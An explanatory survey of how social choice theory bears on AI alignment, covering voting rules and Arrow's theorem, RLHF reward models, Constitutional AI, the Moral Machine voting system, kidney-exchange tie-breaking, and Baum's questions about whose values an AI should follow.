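# From early social choice proposals for AI to the study of voting in language-model feedback

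## Voting rules, human feedback and written principles

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining individuals' preferences or judgments into a collective decision. It grew out of the study of elections. In the 1780s Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet each examined particular ways of counting votes, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form by asking which properties a single method of counting could have at once. The same mathematics applies whether the options are candidates, policies, budgets or job applicants.

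An AI system that serves many people raises the same kind of problem. Between 2016 and 2018, a few researchers proposed using social choice theory to decide what such a system should do when people disagree. Developers later began training language models on the pooled judgments of people who often disagree, and from about 2023 some also asked the public to help write the principles a model follows. Papers on voting theory and AI have multiplied since then. It is unclear how much the early proposals contributed to that growth and how much of it the training methods would have caused anyway.

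### One set of ballots, three winners

A preference profile is the full list of every voter's ranking of the options. A voting rule is a procedure that takes a profile and returns a winner or a collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a profile of 23 voters and three options, which could as well be three replies to the same question from a language model:

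| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. C collects 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Adding up the votes each option receives in head-to-head contests gives the same totals. For example, 15 voters prefer C to A and 10 prefer C to B, which makes 25. C wins about 54 per cent of its pairwise comparisons, B 52 per cent and A 43 per cent. This second method suits data that consist of pairwise comparisons.

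Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the voters' second choices. B has nine first-place votes, A has eight and C has six, so C is eliminated first, even though it won under Borda. Four of C's voters ranked A second and two ranked B second, so A then beats B by 12 to 11.

Ranked pairs, a third rule, starts from the majority preference between each pair of options. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have had another. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, which leaves the order B, C, A and makes B the winner.

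All 23 voters have consistent rankings, and each count applies a different rule to the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that profiles on which voting rules disagree are easy to find.

One might hope that some cleverer rule would escape the trouble. Arrow proved that there is a limit to what it could achieve. His theorem concerns social welfare functions, rules that combine individual rankings into a collective one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it by way of five conditions:

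- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

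When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Theorists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the Borda count violates it. If two of the nine voters with the ranking BCA move A up to second place, C loses two points and drops to 23, and B now wins with 24, even though nobody has changed their mind about how B compares with C. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but fails the second condition, because it can produce a cycle.

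Writers disagree about how much this rules out in practice. Some, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea; others answer that nobody should demand all five conditions. Arrow also allowed only rankings, because he saw no sense in adding the strength of one person's preference to the strength of another's. Allowing comparable grades or utilities provides ways to avoid the impossibility that rankings do not offer. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that combining rankings without dictators, oligarchs or vetoes requires weakening independence, which leaves many rules to choose from, each with known drawbacks.

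### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model using a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. The best-known early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used video clips rather than text. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and robot simulations and chose the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which a reward is hard to write by hand.

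Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They described it as three steps that follow ordinary training on examples.

The first step is to collect comparisons. Annotators, the people who judge model outputs for training, see two summaries of a post and pick the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow many kinds of instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

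The second step is to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single score. The scores have to predict the annotators' choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(y) is the score of response y and r(z) that of response z, then

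P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a game. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. To do this, Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues minimised the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) over all comparisons. The formula includes the prompt and the two responses, but not who chose between them.

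In the third step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Left to itself this process can go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what it has seen. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise becomes

r(y) − β log(P_new(y) / P_start(y)),

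where the two probabilities are those that the new and the starting model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when the pull towards high scores is strong, a small gap in score can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another. A slight error in combining people's judgments may then have a large effect on what the model writes.

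In 2017 it was hard to see a vote in learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues wrote of a single "human overseer" and allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the human answers at random. Treating disagreement as error is reasonable when people are judging backflips. It is less obviously right for InstructGPT, whose annotators sometimes judged responses on controversial subjects and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Some of their disagreement must be carelessness, but some may come from people wanting different things, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as noise around one common scale.

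Suppose the annotators' preferences match those of the 23 voters. Scores cannot form a cycle as the three majorities do, so any scores for A, B and C would contradict at least one majority. The fitting procedure nevertheless ranks the responses, and under idealised conditions its ranking is the same as the Borda count's. Direct preference optimisation, a later method that skips the separate reward model, still trains on a loss built from people's pooled preferences. A heading in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) fairly describes this as "the hidden ballot in the loss function".

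Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly their annotators and researchers. To test whether those preferences carried over to other annotators, they split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, only slightly below the 72.4 per cent for annotators used in training. This is decent evidence that one contractor's judgments resemble another's. But the firm had selected these contractors with a screening test, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English, so the result is weak evidence about the preferences of a wider public.

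### Constitutional AI

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can read through them and say what they add up to. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, at the company Anthropic, tried to replace the labels about harm with a constitution, a written list of principles that developers train a model to follow. (The word already had a use in social choice theory, where Arrow's social welfare functions sometimes go by the name of constitutions. The two senses have little to do with each other.)

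Training has two stages. The first starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The researchers give this model prompts that invite harmful answers, then ask it to criticise its answer against one principle and rewrite it. They repeat this four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. They then train a fresh copy of the language model on the rewritten answers and on examples of helpful answers.

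The second stage is RLHF with a language model replacing the human judges of harm. The model from the first stage produces two responses to a prompt. Another language model compares them using a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and its probabilities for the two options become the label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 comparisons about harm and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They fitted one reward model to the mixture and trained against it as before.

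Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was not quite even, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to favour answers that explain an objection over answers that dodge the question, whereas the instructions behind the older human labels probably rewarded dodging. The experiment shows that AI feedback can make an assistant less harmful, but it is weaker evidence that AI feedback does this better than feedback from people with the same instructions would.

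In terms of voting theory, replacing annotators' judgments of harm with written principles is a smaller change than it seems, because a single score still has to reconcile sixteen principles that are drawn at random and do not always agree. Someone also has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues say that they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Conitzer and colleagues ask how to combine the views of such a group into a constitution that represents it, which is the same aggregation problem applied to the choice of principles. From 2023 on, developers tried to answer this question by experimenting with publicly written constitutions.

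### From 2016 to 2026

The main events fall in this order:

- 2016: Joshua Greene, Francesca Rossi and colleagues publish *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* at AAAI, a large annual conference on AI.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues release their paper on human preferences in June. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) follows in September and cites Greene and colleagues.
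- 2018: *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also cites the 2016 proposal.
- 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) brings learning from comparisons to language models, with tasks in style and summarising.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues train their summariser.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT in March, and Bai and colleagues describe Constitutional AI in December.
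- 2023: Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, and Siththaranjan and colleagues connect reward models to the Borda count. In December a workshop in Berkeley brings together researchers on social choice and on AI safety.
- 2024: Conitzer and colleagues, drawing on that workshop, publish their case for social choice in AI alignment.
- 2026: Halpern and colleagues survey the field. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) continues the work on formal guarantees.

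The papers that join voting theory to RLHF came after InstructGPT, which is consistent with the view that the training methods set off this research but does not prove it. Computer scientists had held a regular workshop on computational social choice since 2006, so the expertise existed long before, yet Conitzer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that little work connected it to the alignment of modern AI. Published methods are also not necessarily used in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the proposed alternatives to standard RLHF as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

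In this report, researchers have taken up an early idea if they use it and credit its source. A citation alone is not enough. For example, Conitzer and colleagues at one point cite the 2017 voting system only to illustrate recruiting evaluators through a purpose-built platform, and that citation by itself would not show that anyone had used the system's voting method.

Researchers rediscover an idea when they make substantially the same proposal, or prove the same result, without citing the earlier work. The link between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count is an example. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind it to Ernst Zermelo, and report that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, each rediscovered it independently. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, well before anyone applied it to RLHF. A missing citation is weaker evidence of rediscovery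 than a history like this, because an author may know a paper and not cite it. Two papers may also resemble each other only because both start from Arrow's work.

An idea counts as dropped if later researchers neither use it nor arrive at it independently. This is the hardest judgment to support, because the idea may survive under a different name and a search for the old one will miss it.

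## Two early systems that learned moral choices from votes: the Moral Machine and kidney exchange

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and three colleagues at Duke University sketched two ways for AI systems to make moral decisions without a separate set of hand-written rules for every application. One was to extend game theory to account for obligations, such as what a person owes to someone who has trusted them with money. The other was to collect people's judgments about many dilemmas, describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, and train a classifier on the judgments.

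In the paper, Conitzer and colleagues briefly discuss how to handle differences in people's moral judgments. A designer could adopt the values of a particular person or group, which they call a type of moral relativism. The designer could also combine the values of many people, for example by building a model of each person's values and having the models vote on the options. The paper does not specify how to build such models or which voting rule to use.

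Some critics worried that a system trained on human judgments could never be morally better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues replied that individuals make idiosyncratic moral mistakes, which cancel out when many views are combined. This is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most respondents share would survive and look like consensus. The reply also treats disagreement as error, when two people who rank a young patient and an old one differently may both have thought hard about it and neither may be mistaken.

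Two groups soon built systems along these lines, one for self-driving cars and one for kidney transplants, and presented them at the 2018 AAAI conference.

### From 18 million comparisons to one set of weights

Ritesh Noothigattu and six colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab wrote *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They quote the Duke suggestion about models that vote, and credit the 2016 position paper by Greene and colleagues as the first to connect social choice with ethical decisions. Their example is a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which will kill someone whatever it does. They meant the system only for cases in which every technical and legal solution has failed. The system works in four steps.

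The first step is to collect comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a website built to study how people judge such accidents. In each session, a visitor sees 13 dilemmas and chooses which of two outcomes the car should bring about in each. Twenty-two features describe an outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs. The total number of characters is a 23rd feature. The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

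The second step is to fit a model to each voter. A voter's model is a list of weights β, one for each feature. Multiplying the features of an outcome x by these weights and adding up gives its average utility for that voter, β·x. On any one occasion the voter's utility for x scatters around this average in a bell curve, so the chance that the voter chooses x over another outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

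where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model. A lead of one point in average utility gives x an 84 per cent chance, and a lead of two points 98 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model behind reward models has the same form with a slightly different curve. Fitting works as it does for a reward model, but on one voter's choices at a time.

In the third step the voters' models become one. A car in an emergency has a split second to decide and cannot consult 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues took the mean of everybody's weights in advance:

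β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

They prove that, for every outcome, this choice brings the merged utility as close as possible to the average of the individual utilities. Closeness here is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They wanted the merged model to reproduce the mix of rankings found in the population, but they saw no straightforward way to compute such a model, so they used average utility as a substitute.

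The fourth step is a vote at run time. The merged model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the options the car faces. The system treats each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking, then applies a voting rule.

Using an averaged model in place of the individual voters, as the third step does, can change the result. Suppose two voters each favour z over x by one point, and a third favours x over z by three. On average x leads by a third of a point, so the merged model gives x a 63 per cent chance and x wins. If the three models had voted separately, z would have won by two to one. Averaging their choice probabilities would also have favoured z, with 56 per cent. Averaging weights lets strength of preference count, which Arrow's framework rules out. The method infers this strength from consistency. A voter whose answers follow the features closely gets larger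 weights than one who wavers, and so affects the average more.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Noothigattu and colleagues faced the usual difficulty that different voting rules choose different winners. Their main theoretical result, Theorem 4.1, removes it. The theorem covers every rule with three properties:

- It is anonymous, meaning that it ignores who cast which ballot.
- It is neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike.
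- It is monotonic, meaning that moving a winning option up in some rankings cannot make it lose or turn a losing option into a winner.

Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules have all three. (Instant runoff is not monotonic, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.) If the profile comes from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first under all these rules. The same holds for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to complete rankings. The paper states the result for the most likely utility, not the average, but both put the options in the same order in these two models.

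The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In a profile generated by one of these models, an option with higher average utility swap-dominates an option with lower. Suppose a neutral, monotonic rule chose b and rejected a. In each of the surplus rankings with a above b, we move b up to just below a, then move a down to where b was. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. But the profile is now the original with a and b exchanged, so by neutrality the rule must choose a. This is a contradiction, so a must have been among the original winners.

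This makes the system simple to run, since it only has to compute β̄·x for each option and take the largest. But it also means that the averaging in the third step removes the kind of disagreement that divides voting rules, and so decides the outcome before the system holds its vote. The majorities that the model generates always follow the order of average utilities, so they cannot form a cycle. Nor could the model ever produce the profile of 23 voters on which Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs each pick a different winner. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), including Noothigattu, call the choice of voting rule a "nonissue" in the Moral Machine system and say that merging may lose a significant amount of accuracy.

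A second theorem in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* supports the same point. On ordinary profiles, the Borda winner can change when losing options are removed. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda chooses x from all five, but y if only w, x and y are available. A car that meets a different set of options each time might therefore choose inconsistently. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this never happens on profiles from a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, either with Borda or with the Copeland rule, which counts the head-to-head contests an option wins. In such a model a single scale lies behind all the ballots, which makes this kind of consistency easy to achieve.

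They also considered summarising the voters as a mixture of several models instead of one, to preserve the differences between groups of voters. They expected this to be more accurate, but their theory would no longer apply, and they left open how to aggregate such a mixture. The choice of voting rule matters more when the summary keeps more of the voters' disagreement.

### What the accuracy figures measure

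Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options per dilemma, they compared the Borda winner under the learned models with the Borda winner under the true ones. The two matched in 84.3 per cent of cases when each voter had answered 30 comparisons and in 92.4 per cent when each had answered 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent. Moral Machine visitors gave about 14 answers on 23 features, which is fewer answers and more features than in any of these tests. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may be too few answers, and point to later work by Kim and colleagues that improves the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

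They tested the merge separately. With simulated voters whose weights were known, the merged model agreed with a Borda vote of the individual models up to 93.9 per cent of the time, and it agreed more often as the number of voters grew. On 3,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data, it agreed with the vote 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten.

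The benchmark for these last two numbers was a Borda vote among rankings sampled from the learned voter models, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would actually have chosen. If the individual models are wrong about the visitors, the merged model and the benchmark share the same mistakes and can still agree. The test shows that reversals like the one with three voters above were rare in this dataset, but it cannot show that the car would do what the public wants.

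Other limits concern the questions voters were asked. Noothigattu and colleagues doubt whether gender and profession should help decide who lives, and note that the dilemmas leave out how probable each death is and how bad the injuries would be. They add that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty. They expect much of that noise to cancel in the later steps but, as with the earlier washing-out argument, this does not apply to errors that people share.

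### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. If each of two patients can use the other's donor, the two pairs swap. Three or more pairs can also swap in a ring, but exchanges keep rings short because all the operations in a ring must happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. With many pairs waiting, finding the swaps that help the most patients is computationally hard, and exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to do it.

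There may be several equally large solutions. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients of type B each have a donor of type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the other two, but the remaining patient goes without a kidney. A standard algorithm's choice between them depends on details of the software. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), the journal version of their 2018 conference paper, Freedman, Schaich Borg, Conitzer and colleagues tried to base this choice on people's moral judgments instead.

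Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online workers to name four facts about a patient that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Workers named age 80 times as a fact to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, and 44 and 9 for general health. The next most popular fact, whether the patient has dependants, was named only 18 times as one to consider. The survey's instructions had used age as an example, which they acknowledge probably helped it rank first.

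They then gave each of the three leading attributes two values, which makes eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 workers saw all 28 possible pairs of profiles and said in each case who should get the kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry weight to each profile, so that the chance of choosing profile i over profile j is

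w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

This is the formula used for reward models, with w(i) in place of exp(r(i)). The most popular profile has a weight of 1 by convention. For comparison, they also used a second set of weights, shown in the last column of the table, with the same order but equal gaps.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Fitted weight | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
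| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

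The matching algorithm runs twice. The first run ignores the profiles and finds the largest number of patients that the exchange can match. The second is limited to solutions of that size and selects the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because the survey had no question about whether two patients of one type should come before three of another.

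They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The algorithm matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the weights, but the weights changed which pairs it matched. Patients of every profile had about the same chance of a match without the weights, but with them, patients of the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom one. Almost all of this effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

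The researchers did not recommend using these weights on real patients. The workers were not necessarily representative of the public and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer. A real scheme would need patients, donors and surgeons to take part and would have to cover more than two ages.

### A preference of 0.9 is not nine times the value

Noothigattu and colleagues saw a deeper problem in the kidney study. Its weights measure how predictably people choose one patient over another, but the algorithm adds them up as if they measured how much good a transplant does. For example, if people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the young patient nine times the weight, since 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. This ratio doesn't measure how much society benefits from saving either patient. People might choose the young patient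 almost every time because they are sure that the case for youth is slightly stronger.

Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own numbers. The top profile has more than four times the weight of the second, but they deny that this makes saving the first patient more than four times as important. They used evenly spaced weights to test how much this matters. In the simulations, the two sets of weights produced very similar matches, as did other sets with the same order, so the matches depended almost entirely on the order of the profiles.

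The sizes of the weights could still affect the choice in principle. Suppose one solution saves the top and bottom patients in the table and another, equally large, saves the second and third. The first solution scores higher under the fitted weights, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced weights, 1.997 to 1.993. Such conflicts evidently mattered little in the simulated pool.

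The objection therefore matters little for this system, because the weights may only break ties. Without that rule, one patient with the top profile would outweigh seven patients, one from each of the other profiles, whose weights add up to only 0.483. Whether it is safe to misread predictability as value depends on what else in the system prevents the weights from being traded off against the number of lives saved.

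### Pooling, averaging and the reward model

Noothigattu and colleagues also say that the kidney study involves no voting and no explicit aggregation of preferences. Freedman and colleagues, however, describe the fitting itself as a way to aggregate moral judgments, and they place it in a tradition that interprets voting as statistical estimation. Their description is better because every worker judged every pair, and with balanced data like this the fitted weights rank the profiles as the Borda count would.

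The two systems discard information about individual voters at different stages. The kidney study pools all the answers at the start, so its model cannot distinguish a population in which 90 per cent of people always favour the young patient from one in which everyone favours the young patient nine times in ten. The Moral Machine system can still distinguish these populations after its second step, because it has a model of each voter, but it discards the difference in the third. Both systems end by placing every option on a single scale.

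Standard reward models are closer to the kidney study because they also pool everyone's choices. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) describes the preference data for language models as a sample of pairs, each with an individual and an issue. The usual fitting procedure does not use the individual's identity, so people who label more comparisons have more influence. In the kidney study, however, all 289 workers counted equally because each answered the same 28 questions.

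Theorem 4.1 also has a consequence for reward models. Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of Plackett-Luce, so if one reads a reward model's scores as a Plackett-Luce model of the annotators, the highest-scoring response is a winner under every rule the theorem covers. Choosing among those rules after fitting the usual reward model is therefore too late to affect the result.

The 0.9 objection is more serious for language models than for kidney exchange, because the size of a gap in score affects how far reinforcement learning shifts a model, and no rule limits the scores to breaking ties. The kidney study also decided openly which facts could count. For example, most participants rejected race as a criterion, and the profiles leave it out. A reward model takes in the full text of a response, and nobody has voted on which features of that text may affect the score.

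### What averaging does to a minority

Five years after the conference version of the Moral Machine paper, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) at Carnegie Mellon examined how its merging step affects people in the minority. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* models a population of two groups, in which the minority makes up a share α, less than half. Everyone in a group has the same list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow, and only the arrow's direction affects how the group ranks outcomes. If the outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, two groups whose arrows are γ degrees apart disagree about γ/180 of all pairs.

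Averaging produces a third arrow between the two. The minority wins the disputes in which this averaged arrow gives a different answer from the majority's, so the minority's share of the disputes is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's, divided by γ. Feffer and colleagues find that this share is always below α and shrinks as the groups grow further apart. A minority of 30 per cent wins 26 per cent of the disputes when the groups disagree about half of all cases, and 13 per cent when they disagree about five cases in six.

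The picture gets worse if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report an arrow that tilts far enough the other way to bring the average back to what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game and look for pure equilibria, in which each group makes one definite report and neither would gain by changing it. Such an equilibrium exists only if

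γ < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)).

The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent and about 125 for one of 45 per cent. A stable pair of reports exists only below the limit, which rules out groups that are nearly opposed or nearly equal in size. When the pair is stable, the majority wins every dispute. The paper argues informally that no conspiracy is necessary, as long as individuals know how large the groups are and where the average points.

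The strategic result probably has little bearing on the answers the Moral Machine collected. Its visitors were answering a survey about how people judge accidents, and had no reason to think they were programming cars. They also answered one dilemma at a time, while the players in the game report their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues adopt this simplification to isolate the effect of averaging. If a manufacturer announced that the answers would govern real vehicles, visitors would have an incentive to exaggerate.

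The result for honest voters does not depend on any of this, but its importance depends on what averaging is compared with. If the two groups voted on each case, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging treats the minority better than majority rule does. It treats the minority worse than proportionality, the standard Feffer and colleagues use, under which a group of 30 per cent would prevail in 30 per cent of disputes. Proportionality is an attractive standard for a long series of decisions, where a permanent minority could otherwise lose every time, but it is less obviously right for a single decision that everybody must live with.

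Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the mean. Taking the median of each weight separately prevents any single person from gaining by a false report, but in the two-group model the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It gives the minority exactly its share in expectation, and nobody has a reason to lie. But economists have found it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance, and people may be especially reluctant to settle fatal accidents this way. Feffer and colleagues end by doubting that any mechanism can reconcile conflicting values without discussion among the people who hold them.

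The Moral Machine paper comes closest to answering this objection with its earlier proposal to use a mixture of models. In the two-group example, a mixture of two models would represent both groups exactly. Someone would still have to choose a rule for deciding between the groups, and a majority rule would produce the same result that Feffer and colleagues object to.

### Keeping the voters separate

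Some of the same researchers had already built a system that works without the merge. It was for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that has to decide which organisation should receive each food donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees build models of their own views, and the models then voted. Many of the participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and according to Noothigattu and colleagues the resulting models predicted a voter's choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

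Kahng and colleagues use the term virtual democracy for this approach, which learns a model of each person's preferences and decides new cases by a vote based on the predicted preferences. They count the Moral Machine system as an example, but one that also had to merge the models because it had 1.3 million voters and split-second decisions to make. A system for allocating food donations has a little more time and only a few dozen models to consult, so it can predict each voter's ranking of hundreds of recipient organisations and combine the rankings with a voting rule. The choice of rule now makes a difference.

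Because predicted ballots contain errors, Kahng and colleagues look for a voting rule that gives the same result on the predictions as it would on the voters' true rankings. They assume that each predicted ranking varies around that voter's true ranking according to the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d. Here d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ lies between 0 and 1, so rankings with more errors are less likely.

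Under this assumption they prove that the Borda count is robust. If one option leads another by a moderate margin in average Borda score on the true ballots, the chance that the predictions reverse them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. This is roughly because a prediction that swaps two neighbours in a ranking of hundreds moves each by a single point, and different voters' errors tend to cancel. The same does not hold for rules that follow the pairwise majorities whenever those form a consistent order, such as ranked pairs. For these rules, they construct a profile with clear margins on which every such rule is likely to put some pair in the wrong order.

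The second theorem concerns a single profile constructed for the proof, so it does not show that ranked pairs would usually go wrong on food donations. The first theorem assumes that errors are random and independent between voters. Learned models can make the same errors, for example if they all lack a feature that many voters care about, and those errors would add up instead of cancelling. The argument for Borda also concerns only noise, so it gives no reason to think that Borda treats voters more fairly than another rule would. Feffer and colleagues point out that replacing averaging with Borda does not necessarily end strategic voting.

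The food project tested whether voters thought their models represented them, which neither earlier system could do. Participants in *WeBuildAI* were confident that the models they had built represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also report that taking part improved the fairness of the procedure and the distribution of food, and exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff had been making decisions. The participants were few, well informed and had a stake in the result, so the findings may not apply to a million visitors to a website.

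Research on kidney exchange also moved on from the single pooled scale. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used human-subject data from the Duke group and a model economists developed to estimate demand for cars among buyers with different tastes. Person-by-person models later returned in research on language models, where there are again too many people to consult one at a time.

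## Baum and Prasad on whose values an AI should follow

The Moral Machine counted anyone who visited its website and answered, and the kidney study counted 289 online workers. In both cases, the researchers chose whose judgments would matter before collecting any. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought that AI designers could not avoid such choices and that writers on AI ethics had given them too little attention. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examined the idea that an AI should act on the combined ethical views of society. The paper belongs with the early proposals despite its date because, as Baum explains, the journal posted it online in September 2017 but did not assign it to an issue until March 2020.

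Baum found the idea in two earlier lines of work. One is bottom-up ethics, in which a machine learns morality from the people around it, much as a child does. The other is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Such an AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the AI and "had grown up farther together", and it would act on those wishes where they agree, rather than on what people want now.

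Designers might leave moral questions to society for three reasons. People arguably deserve a say in decisions that affect them, and Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Designers may also prefer not to do moral philosophy, or they may expect a crowd to reach better answers than an individual. Baum set this last reason aside because "better" needs a standard, and using the crowd's own opinion as that standard would be circular. He argued that the other two reasons are weaker than they seem.

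### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum's central claim is that society has many combined views rather than a single one for an AI to discover. Designers select one of them when they decide who has standing (whose values count), how to measure each individual's values, and how to aggregate them.

His main example of standing is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Speed benefits the occupants, while the extra energy use and pollution affect everyone else, who have no standing. A study he cites found that the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13 per cent depending on their programming, which would add up to a lot of energy across a worldwide fleet.

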